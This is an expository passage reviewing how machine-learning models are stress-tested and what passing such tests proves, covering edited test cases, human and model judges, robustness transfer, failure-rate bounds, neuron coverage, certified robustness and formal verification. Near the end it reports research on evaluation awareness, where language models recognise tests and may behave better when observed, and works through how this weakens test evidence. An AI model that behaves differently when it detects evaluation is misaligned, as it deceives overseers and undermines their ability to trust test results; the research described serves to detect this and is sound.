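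Changing one feature at a time can produce nonsensical cases because features are related. An earlier method changed a breast cancer patient in her sixties to one in her thirties but still listed her menopause as occurring at 40 or later. It also changed an employee's job to executive with a salary of under $3,000 a month.

The third requirement therefore has a limit. If a feature is tied to others, a tester can hold the others fixed or keep the case plausible, but not both. The choice depends on what the test is for, as it does with the plain and adjusted swaps of a loan applicant's sex. But testers can't learn from an impossible patient how a model behaves across real ones.

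Mayne and colleagues draw most of their data from real records instead of inventing cases. They pair records that differ in at most two features, so every case is plausible. But if two features differ and the answer changes, testers can't tell which feature was responsible. The procedure also skips any record with fewer than ten such neighbours. These are the unusual records, so the method loses edge cases, as the automatic validators do.

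### Using a model as judge

A language model can also screen the edits. Suppose 50 of 1,000 edited items are faulty, and the model rejects 80% of the faulty items and 5% of the sound ones. Screening then leaves ten faulty items in the set and removes about 48 sound ones, which looks worthwhile.

A model is a poor judge of test cases if it makes the same mistakes as the model being tested. For example, a vision-language model that counts four legs on a five-legged dog would, as judge, report that the edit adding the fifth leg had failed. Testers would then discard the picture and miss the error that the test was meant to find. Mayne and colleagues note that earlier work used model judges to screen inserted words and still ended up with incoherent sentences. A judge from a different family of models may help, but testers can only tell how much by comparing its judgments with people's on a sample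 of cases.

Automatic scores are safer for tuning a generator than for approving individual test cases. Weissl and colleagues found that, across different settings of HyNeA, a standard measure of image quality gave a ranking similar to viewers' own (a rank correlation of 0.82). That measure compares whole collections of pictures, so it can't identify an individual picture that should show a pizza but no longer does.

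### Two judges, and what to do when they disagree

Testers usually have at least two people label each item without seeing the expected answer, and keep the items on which they agree. If two people are each right 90% of the time, make mistakes independently, and choose the same wrong label whenever both are wrong, they agree on 82% of items. About 1.2% of those agreed labels are wrong. Real mistakes are less independent, because a misleading picture tends to mislead both people.

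Having people judge everyday pictures is cheap. Weissl and colleagues paid about $2 for a survey with 22 pictures, so two judgements on each of 1,000 pictures would cost around $180. Unreliable answers raise the cost, and in another of their surveys only about 72% of responses were usable. Tasks that need expertise cost far more, which is probably why the audit of the mathematics problems stopped at 50.

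People may also disagree. In the HyNeA study, agreement among viewers was 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two answers were equally common, that would mean two viewers agreed about 67% of the time. If people also answered the unedited items, as in the human comparison for contrast sets, testers could see how much of the disagreement came from the edits.

Discarding disputed items makes the remaining labels more trustworthy but changes what the test measures. Riccio and Tonella discarded between 24% and 32% of each generator's house-number pictures and ten of Sinvad's 20 pizza photographs. Six of the remaining ten photographs were valid, which gives the 60% in the table. Counting the disputed photographs as invalid would give 30%, and counting them as valid would give 80%. Maryam and colleagues divided by all pictures, including disputed ones, so their validity rates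 look worse than Riccio and Tonella's for reasons unrelated to the generators.

Dropping disputed items also changes the tested model's measured error rate. Suppose a model fails on 5% of 800 clear items and 40% of 200 borderline ones, or 12% overall. If the judges disagree about half of the borderline items and the tester drops those, the measured rate falls to 8.9%. Testers can reduce this distortion by reporting the disputed items as a separate group, or by letting judges answer "unsure" and counting those answers, as Weissl and colleagues did. This matters most when hard cases are also dangerous. *DILLEMA* excluded two of its 15 questions about pedestrians because viewers could not agree whether the pedestrian was still there.

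## Do results on these tests carry over to other conditions?

Even when every case in a test is valid, the test covers only one kind of difficulty. A score on artificially foggy pictures would be more useful if it also predicted how a model performs in real weather or with a new camera. To see whether results carry over in this way, researchers have run many models through several tests and compared the scores. A model's ordinary accuracy often predicts its accuracy on newly collected data, but its score on one stress test is usually a poor predictor of its score on another.

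### Models that differ only in their random seed

Training starts from random numbers generated from a *seed*, so repeating it with another seed gives a different model from the same data and code. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do about equally well on ordinary test data. Those models may still behave differently under other conditions.

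Suppose the bank trains its loan model twice, and savings get a weight of zero in the first model and 0.02 in the second. A typical applicant has savings of 5, which adds only 0.1 to the second model's score and rarely changes the decision, so the two models have almost the same accuracy. For the pensioner with savings of 900, the second model adds 18, which raises the score from 12 to 30, enough for approval.

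D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, each with a different random seed. For BiT, a larger classifier, they repeated the last stage of training 30 times from different random starting values. They tested all 80 models on strongly corrupted copies of the test photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of new photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between models in brackets.

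| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

On pixelated pictures, a ResNet-50 could plausibly score anywhere from 15% to 24%, depending only on its seed.

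Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not predict accuracy on corrupted ones, which is unsurprising because the models' ordinary scores differed by no more than chance would produce. Accuracy on one corruption also did not clearly predict accuracy on another, which is more informative. With 50 models, though, a correlation must reach about 0.28 to be distinguishable from zero, so weak correlations may exist.

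The same thing happened with a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues made ten versions, again differing only in their random starting values, and tested them on a type of camera that was missing from the training data. The versions' AUC varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set, even after accounting for the small number of new pictures (287, against 3,712). Two of the versions gave probabilities that matched the actual frequency of disease about equally well on the four camera types in the training data, but their probabilities clearly differed on the new camera.

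A stress-test result therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested, and a developer who retrains has to test again. Researchers who compare two training methods need several models from each. If they train only one ResNet-50 per method, a three-point gap on pixelated pictures could easily come from the random seeds.

Developers can also build a required behaviour into training. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) predicted ten-year survival from the records of 85,432 prostate cancer patients. Doctors expect that, all else equal, a higher cancer stage never improves the chance of survival. A neural network and a tree-based model trained on the same data both broke this rule, in different ways. The researchers asked clinicians which features should raise or lower the prediction, then constrained the tree-based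 model to follow those directions. It performed as well as before. This method works only for rules that someone can state in advance.

### Ordinary accuracy as a predictor

The large comparisons of image classifiers date from 2020 and 2021. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and scored each on ordinary test data and on data that differed in some way, such as satellite pictures from later years. In most cases the two accuracies were related by

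Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

where Φ⁻¹ is the function used earlier to relate noise to margins, and a and b depend on the change in the data. The conversion is needed because accuracy can't exceed 100%, which would bend a straight line. If a = 1 and b = −0.5, for example, models with ordinary accuracies of 80%, 90% and 95% score about 63%, 78% and 87% on the new data.

The fit was close. On a scale where 1 means that every model lies exactly on the line, it was 0.996 for ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected in the same way as the original ImageNet test set, and 0.984 for the satellite pictures. This is compatible with what D'Amour and colleagues found, because the models of Miller and colleagues ranged from poor to excellent, and a line can show that a 90% model will beat a 70% model without showing which of two 90% models is better.

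Results also departed from the line in some cases, including on some kinds of artificial noise. The most serious exception was finding tumours in tissue samples. Models that were 95% accurate on samples from familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on samples from a new hospital that prepared and photographed its tissue differently. A tester can't tell whether a line exists without scoring many models on labelled data from the new conditions, and anyone with that data can use it to measure their own model directly.

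### Artificial corruptions and natural changes

If ordinary accuracy predicts so much, a better score on changed data may only mean that the model is better in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore define *effective robustness* as

ρ = accuracy on the changed data − accuracy predicted by the line

With the line in the example above, a model that scores 90% on ordinary data and 80% on the new data has an effective robustness of 2 points. A model that scores 95% and 85% has an effective robustness of −2 points, although it does better on both tests.

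Taori and colleagues tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes mostly did not predict robustness to natural ones. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corruptions such as noise and blur (about 6% of the variance) and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. Comparisons with other natural changes gave similar results.

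These figures are for averages over many corruptions, and some single corruptions, such as changed brightness, predicted natural robustness better. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) also reports that some sets of corruptions are much more predictive than others, and offers a way to choose them. But training on a corruption that predicts natural robustness well may not improve that robustness much. Taori and colleagues found that training on pictures with changed brightness did not make models substantially more robust to newly collected photographs.

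Training on adversarial images made classifiers more consistent across neighbouring frames of a video. On one set of videos, their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but their accuracy was 8.5 points lower than that of comparable models with ordinary training. Only larger and more varied training data helped across several natural changes, and the gains were small. At best, it reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

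Progress on ImageNet-A, the set of pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong, also does not reliably predict progress on other tests. Among models better than ResNet-50, each extra point of ordinary accuracy came with a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Later models improved much more slowly on test sets that were not filtered by a model's errors.

### Averages that hide a reversal

The line relates averages, and an average can improve while results get worse for most cases. Suppose model B has higher ordinary accuracy than model A, and both classify 1,000 X-rays from a new hospital. On 400 of them, A gets 50% right and B gets 90%. On the other 600, A gets 70% right and B gets 60%. B is more accurate overall, at 72% to A's 62%, but less accurate on the larger group.

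Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard datasets for groups of examples on which ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to performance. In the chest X-ray test, they trained 1,800 models on four collections and tested them on a fifth. Across models, the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the fifth collection was 0.86. They then used a program to search for a subset of the fifth collection with the lowest possible correlation. It found 55,000 X-rays, 77% of the collection, on which the correlation was −0.60, meaning that models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to do worse.

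Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers checked the subset on models that the search had not used. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the result either, since the correlation was near zero for the X-rays that were misclassified most often. But the search was designed to find the strongest reversal, so −0.60 overstates what a hospital should expect for a group of patients chosen in advance. The subset is also hard to recognise, since one group of lung-lining conditions appeared in 68% of it and 61% of the whole collection. The size of such subsets varied too, and in a set of sketches of objects, a clear reversal was possible for only about 6% of the pictures.

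Salaudeen and colleagues attribute the reversals to spurious correlations. Similarly, *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that methods for predicting a model's accuracy on unlabeled new data failed on datasets whose subgroups carried strong spurious correlations.

### Medical questions with the picture removed

More recent studies examine whether models with high benchmark scores also do well in stress tests. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions with pictures from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. Its five scored tests removed the picture from all questions, removed it from 175 questions that clinicians said required it, reordered the answer options, replaced wrong options with irrelevant ones, and swapped the picture for one that made a different option correct. The table shows the accuracy of four of the models, in per cent, before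 and after each change.

| Change | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture removed, NEJM | 80.9 → 67.6 | 80.0 → 65.0 | 80.9 → 67.0 | 66.9 → 37.3 |
| Picture removed, JAMA | 86.6 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 74.9 | 84.8 → 82.7 | 69.9 → 68.9 |
| Picture removed, questions that need it | 66.3 → 37.7 | 67.4 → 37.1 | 61.7 → 37.7 | 46.3 → 3.4 |
| Options reordered, no picture | 37.7 → 32.0 | 37.1 → 33.1 | 37.7 → 31.4 | 3.4 → 0.6 |
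| All wrong options replaced, no picture | 37.7 → 20.0 | 37.1 → 17.1 | 37.7 → 20.0 | 3.4 → 2.3 |
| Picture swapped | 83.3 → 51.7 | 80.8 → 47.5 | 76.7 → 52.5 | 36.7 → 41.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored the same on the JAMA benchmark, but without pictures Gemini lost almost ten points and o3 only two. Three models scored far above the 20% expected from guessing on questions that needed a picture, even when it was missing. Their scores fell to about 20% when the wrong options were replaced with irrelevant ones, so they had probably been relying on familiar combinations of question and options. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it often refused to answer, which is arguably the right response to a missing picture.

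The test with swapped pictures is weaker evidence because it used only 40 questions. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that the new pictures may be harder to read, but they report no human scores that would show how much harder.

They also combine the tests into a robustness score, the average of 1 − f over the five tests, where f measures how far accuracy moved. For the questions that needed a picture, f is (accuracy without the picture − 20) / 80, which gives 0.22 for GPT-5. Using the published figures, the robustness score is about 0.83 for GPT-5 and 0.95 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o scores higher partly because it refused so often and partly because it had less accuracy to lose. With swapped pictures, it was still right less often than GPT-5. A robustness score of this kind is misleading unless accuracy is reported with it.

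Gu and colleagues then had three clinicians rate what each benchmark requires. The NEJM questions required both reasoning and close reading of pictures. The JAMA questions required reasoning, but most could be answered from the text alone, which explains why removing the pictures made so little difference. Three other benchmarks depended on pictures but required little reasoning, and another, OmniMedVQA, required little of either. A high score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence about performance on another. Writing reports on chest X-rays is even less like answering these questions. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o on all five question benchmarks but did slightly worse on all five measures of report quality.

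### Medical histories told by patients

In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) tested seven language models on 240 clinical cases. They gave each model a clean version of every case and a version with a complication, such as irrelevant detail, emotional language or a patient who contradicts the laboratory results. On the clean versions, each model found between 92.5% and 95% of the relevant facts.

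The models' rankings then depended on the complication. GPT-5 performed best with irrelevant detail but was the least stable of the four largest models when patients contradicted the evidence. It changed nine of 33 correct judgements, for instance when a patient with signs of alcohol-related liver disease denied drinking. DeepSeek changed two of 34. With so few cases, GPT-5's true rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 46%, and DeepSeek's from about 1% to 20%.

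A compressed version of the Qwen3 model changed only about 5% of its correct judgements in these cases, but Shen and colleagues don't regard its answers as stable clinical judgement because it was so poor at extracting information from complicated histories. They compare it to a patient with advanced cirrhosis whose liver enzymes look normal because few liver cells remain to release them.

On Shen and colleagues' main index, which rewards brevity as well as completeness, GPT-5 scored about 5.1 and the compressed model about 2.7 on the clean versions. With irrelevant detail added, they scored 4.98 and 1.06, so much of the gap was there before any stress. Shen and colleagues' claim that the models performed uniformly well before the stress therefore depends on the measure.

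Extra medical training also failed to carry over to cases where patients contradicted the evidence. A small Qwen3 model abandoned 27% of its correct judgements in these cases, and a version trained further on medical texts abandoned 50%. This result comes from one pair of models, and the difference could be due to chance.

### When the tests become training data

Developers can train a model on the kinds of edits it failed to notice. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) introduced this approach for judging whether a second sentence follows from a first. People edited one of the two sentences so that the correct answer changed, and the edited pairs became training examples. The table gives percentage accuracy after training on different sets.

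| Training examples | Original pairs | First sentence edited | Second sentence edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 originals | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 3,300 with the first sentence edited | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| 3,300 with the second sentence edited | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 8,300, originals and both edits | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

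Compared with training on an ordinary set of the same size, training on the mixed set raised accuracy on edited first sentences by 20 points and lowered it on the originals by about four. Training on 500,000 ordinary examples did not produce that gain, though it gave better results than the mixed set on edited second sentences. The edits also weakened the shortcut of guessing from the second sentence alone. A model that saw only that sentence scored 69% after ordinary training and 44% after training on the mixed set.

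The second row of the table shows that training only on edited first sentences raised accuracy on those but lowered it on edited second sentences, from 59.5% to 50.1%. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) found that models did well on the type of edit they had trained on but not always on other types. Training on broad types of edit, such as replacing any phrase, carried over better than training on narrow ones. When the size of the training set was held fixed, including more types of edit gave higher accuracy on a different dataset.

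Gains from training on one type of edit sometimes carry over to another. In *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* (2021), some edits changed what a question referred to, and others changed what the question asked about that subject. Training on either type improved answers to questions edited in the other way.

Newer work generates the edits with language models, and the quality of the edits limits the benefit. Wang and colleagues found that their multilingual edits, which often had faults, had mixed effects on performance and robustness. In *Macro* (2026), adding edits from one generator lowered accuracy on both datasets, by 0.8% and 2.2%, while edits from the paper's own method raised it on both. Those scores are for ordinary test data, so they don't show whether the models became more robust. Most of this research used smaller models, and *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that fine-tuning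 large language models on such data has received little attention.

A bank that retrains its loan model on pairs of applications that differ only in district can expect the district bonus to shrink, but it has no reason to expect the model to start using savings as a factor. The model's score on further district pairs will also overstate its general robustness, so the bank needs to test new kinds of edits to find out what else has changed.

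### From tests to failures in use

All of these comparisons are between datasets, and none tracked models in everyday use. The closest to practice used pictures from a new hospital or camera. Developers of forecasts of rare failures at scale also checked them against more test queries, not against failures after release. Taori and colleagues quote a comment on an attempt to use an eye-screening network in practice: "an accuracy assessment from a lab goes only so far". The replays of the Mythos 5 attack started from a real incident and made a test of it, so they can't show whether the test would have predicted the incident.

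For a direct comparison, researchers would have to check about 23,500 uses of each model to have an 80% chance of telling a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%. They would also need many released models, because a worthless test would put three models in the right order by chance one time in six. Developers may also retrain or withhold models that do badly on their tests. The released models would then have similar scores, and a test could look useless even though it had kept the worst models out of use.

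## What does passing such tests prove?

Passing such tests doesn't prove that a model *never* makes some mistake, though a single valid failure can disprove it. In the loan example, if changing one applicant's address to district A turns a refusal into an approval, the claim that addresses don't affect decisions is false. If the decisions stay the same for a thousand applicants, the claim could still be false, because the model might treat the next applicant differently.

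Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have only *negative predictive power*. If a model gets a member of the set wrong, its decision boundary is in the wrong place near that input. But the boundary may still be wrong nearby even if the model gets every member right, because annotators can't label every input in the neighbourhood. A contrast-set score is therefore an upper limit on how well the model's boundary matches the correct one. Ordinary and adversarial test sets have the same limitation.

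A single failure doesn't refute a claim about a failure rate, such as that a model fails in fewer than one use in 1,000. Passes also support such a claim more strongly than they support a claim that the model never fails, because a long run of them makes a high failure rate unlikely.

### What a run without failures rules out

Suppose a model fails on a share p of the inputs it meets in use, and a tester draws n of those inputs independently at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean run would take remarkable luck, so the tester rules out every value of p for which that chance is below 5%. The largest value left solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

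p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Tests, all passed | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, with 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

The true failure rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but these tests can't establish that. The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars' test miles. One failure in n tests raises the limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the developer then retrains the model to fix that failure, the count of tests starts again from zero.

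The formula assumes independent tests. If a tester writes ten paraphrases of each of 100 questions, and the model always passes or fails all ten together, the 1,000 passes count as only 100 independent passes and the limit is 3%.

The formula also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of real use, which hand-picked edge cases are not. Suppose 1% of loan applicants earn their income in a foreign currency, and the model gets all of them wrong. If the tester's 1,000 edge cases include no such applicant, the model can pass every test. The formula then gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the error rate, although the true rate is at least 1%. A random sample of 1,000 applications would almost certainly have included some of these people. Reweighting the edge cases can't make up for their absence. If the tester draws cases at random from a defined group, such as retired applicants, the limit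 does hold for that group.

Even a valid limit counts all failures equally, as an accuracy score does, so Rostamzadeh and colleagues recommend that testers also record how serious each possible failure would be.

### Counting what the tests exercised

Programmers often measure what share of a program's lines their tests run. This is almost useless for a neural network, because nearly every input runs the same lines. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed measuring *neuron coverage* instead, which is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The 10,000 standard test images covered 58%, 76% and 84% of the neurons in three networks that classify digits, which suggested that ordinary testing left much of a network unexplored. But coverage depends heavily on the threshold. In one example with six neurons, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 cuts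 coverage from 67% to 17%.

A pass on a high-coverage test set would be worth more if high coverage meant thorough testing. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) looked for a link between the two in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They modified two adversarial attacks so that the altered images would also activate more neurons, and produced 2,095 test sets for eight models. They then compared coverage with three things a tester might want, making 64 comparisons for each.

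| Property of the test set | Strong positive link with coverage | Negative link with coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs that fool the model | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Realistic inputs | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread over the model's possible answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

An attack that must also raise coverage has two goals, so it is unsurprising that it succeeds somewhat less often. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making coverage the goal when generating tests, but they don't call coverage useless.

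Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared eight coverage measures with estimates of adversarial robustness across 100 image classifiers. Models with higher neuron coverage were slightly less robust by one estimate, with rank correlations between −0.16 and −0.29, and no different by another. When the team retrained models on adversarial images, larger gains in coverage were not associated with larger gains in robustness. The team ran the same standard images through every model when comparing coverage with robustness, so that comparison shows that high coverage does not indicate a robust model. It does not show whether a test set with higher coverage finds more faults in a given model.

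*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for such weak links. Coverage measures divide a network's possible behaviour into regions, but adversarial examples turn up throughout those regions, so one correct answer in a region is poor evidence about the other inputs there. The paper also suggests that earlier high-coverage test sets found many faults because their makers were searching for adversarial examples, not because of the coverage.

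Supporters of coverage can reply that tools guided by it find *different* faults. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) reports some support for this from experiments on nine models. A coverage-guided tool exposed fewer failures than standard adversarial attacks did, but training on the attack images didn't repair the failures that the tool had found. Coverage itself may contribute little, however, because retraining models on the tool's images that had raised coverage helped no more than retraining them on the images that hadn't.

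Another reply is that neuron coverage was a crude first attempt. Neural Coverage, a measure from 2023, drops the threshold and uses the variance of each neuron's output and the covariances between neurons. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, object that extra tests can lower the total. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Two more tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lower it to 62.5, though the tester has now checked more. The measure's designers avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the total, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed the result by up to 10%. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

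### Proofs within a radius

A certificate covers every input within a stated distance of a given one, including inputs that nobody has tested. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to obtain one for an image classifier of any size. They build a second, "smoothed" classifier, which returns whichever answer the original gives most often on noisy copies of the picture. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the original gives that answer on a share p of the copies (more than half), the smoothed classifier's answer can't change within a distance of

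R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so R is 1.16.

This is the earlier formula linking noise to margins, with p in place of 1 − μ. Moving the picture by a distance d moves its noisy copies by the same distance. The share of copies with the old answer falls most if the original classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, in which case the share drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a move of 0.5 lowers the share from 99% to 91% at worst. A move of 1.16 could lower it to 50%, at which point another answer could replace the old one.

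A tester can only estimate p by sampling, so the zero-failure formula applies again. If all n noisy copies get the same answer, p is at least 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per picture and 99.9% confidence. At σ = 0.5, these settings limit the radius to about 1.9, even for a classifier that never changes its answer. The sampling condition is easy to meet here because the tester generates the noise.

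The table shows their results on ImageNet, using the best noise level for each radius.

| Radius | Correct, with a certificate for that radius | Correct on the original pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 12% | 44% |

The original classifiers were versions of ResNet-50 trained on noisy pictures. With ordinary training, ResNet-50 gets about 76% of the original pictures right, so the classifiers with the guarantee are substantially less accurate.

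The radius applies only to the smoothed classifier and is a straight-line distance between two lists of pixel values. It covers faint changes, but not fog, a new camera or a different pose. Brightening a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels by 1% of the full scale moves it by 0.01 × √150,528, or 3.9, which is beyond every radius in the table. Each certificate also covers only one picture and took 110 seconds to compute.

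A certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. For the pensioner with large savings, it would guarantee that the bank keeps refusing the loan after small changes to the application.

### Formal verification in 2025 and 2026

A formal verifier takes a network, a range for each input and a property, and tries either to prove that the property holds throughout those ranges or to find a counterexample. For example, among loan applicants outside district A with incomes from 43 to 47 and debts from 9 to 11, the lowest possible score is 43 − 22 = 21. This proves, without any tests, that the model approves all of them. For a neural network, such calculations often give a range of outputs too wide to settle the question. The verifier then splits the inputs into smaller ranges and repeats the calculation on each.

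The annual competition for these tools has grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 13 tools and 24 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which two developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, settled 3,108.

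The 94% figure is no guide to the systems most people use. The entrants voted on which problems to include in the main track, and most of the networks had between a few thousand and a few million parameters. The largest had 138 million, while large language models have billions. One set of problems concerns language, but its networks have about 4,000 parameters each and receive a sentence as a list of 30 numbers. The verifier checks a box that contains the numbers for a sentence's known paraphrases. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

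Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it somewhat less accurate. One such network classified 83.5% of a set of small photographs correctly. With up to 1,000 seconds per photograph, the winning tool could prove for 66.0% that the answer was correct and would stay the same under any change of up to two steps out of 255 in each colour value. A wider version of the network was more accurate, at 85.4%, but the tool could prove this for only 60.3% of the photographs and ran out of time on 14%.

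Verifiers also have bugs. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, returned 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a required counterexample, while the winner returned one. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but a running network rounds its numbers, and very close to a boundary the rounding can change the answer. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that others can check.

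Someone also has to write the property down. This is feasible for one of the competition's oldest problems, an aircraft collision-avoidance network whose five inputs describe the aircraft's situation. But nobody can specify a range of pixel values that contains every picture of a pedestrian and nothing else.

### How a pass loses its value

A published test can end up in the training data of later models, which may then recall the answers. This is called *contamination*. Suppose a model has memorised 900 of 1,000 test questions. Only the other 100 then count as evidence, so a perfect score puts the upper limit on the failure rate for new questions at 3% instead of 0.3%. Ismailov and Asanova saw signs of such recall when models solved programming exercises with most of the description removed.

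Using a test to choose between models weakens it as evidence, even if no model was trained on it. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 0.3%, and runs 1,000 tests on each. A single version has about a 5% chance of passing them all. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 passes them all is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A perfect score is therefore unlikely for any one version but likely for the best of 20, so the team needs fresh tests to measure the chosen version's failure rate. The 2025 verification competition guarded against a similar problem by having entrants choose their tools' settings before the organisers published the final test sets.

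Fresh tests don't help if a model can recognise that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model remarked so often that it was being tested. The paper also reports that, in each of six models, a simple classifier could use internal activations to separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. This separation is far from perfect, and it doesn't establish that the models act on the difference.

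*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models. Signs that the models recognized a test persisted when the researchers reworded the prompts, and steering the models' internal values could alter those signs. The paper distinguishes several kinds of awareness and warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind was measured.

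Some tests are easier to recognise as tests than others. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure how recognisable individual benchmarks are, using transcripts from current safety tests and from real use. Testers can use it to identify easily recognised benchmarks before relying on their results.

Passing a set of tests can be much weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time in real use and in tests it doesn't recognise, but never in tests it does recognise. If it recognises 90% of tests, its failure rate in testing is only 0.1%, and it has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row. If it recognised none of them, the chance would be about 1 in 23,000. Recognition doesn't weaken the evidence if the model behaves the same way regardless.

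Building tests from records of real use should remove some of the clues, such as invented names and tidy problems, and it brings the tests closer to the random sample that the zero-failure formula requires. But the records show what people asked of an earlier model, and their requests may change with a more capable one. For agents, testers usually still have to simulate the systems the agent acts on, as in the replays of the Mythos 5 attack, and the simulation can reveal that it is a test.

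### When a pass is strong evidence

The more likely a fault is to make a model fail a test, the stronger the evidence a pass gives against that fault. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a particular fault, and that a model without it would pass. If the test would expose the fault 95% of the time, a pass lowers the probability of the fault to about 5%. If the test would expose it only 5% of the time, a pass lowers the probability only to about 49%.

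Testers can estimate a test's chance of exposing a fault by planting faults. Kim and colleagues used a program that imitates developers' common mistakes to make 101 faulty versions of a classifier of small photographs. The ordinary test set exposed 44 of them. The researchers then altered the test pictures to bring them closer to the decision boundary, without changing the original model's answers, and the altered set exposed 46. If real faults are as hard to find as the planted ones, a model with a 50% chance of having a fault would still have a 36% chance after passing the ordinary set. It is unknown whether real faults are that hard to find, because the field still lacks a comprehensive collection of them, as Kim and colleagues note.

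A tester can also choose cases that a suspected fault would be almost certain to affect. The model refuses the pensioner at either address, so changing the address can't reveal the district bonus. For an applicant who scores 19, the same change would expose any bonus of 1 or more. The tester can't see the scores but can find such an applicant by bisection on income. If the bonus is the same for everyone, one pass with this applicant is better evidence than a thousand passes with applicants far from the boundary. A real network might favour the district only for some kinds of applicant, so the tester would need pairs like this from many parts of the data.

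## How are the checks used as evidence in safety cases and regulation?

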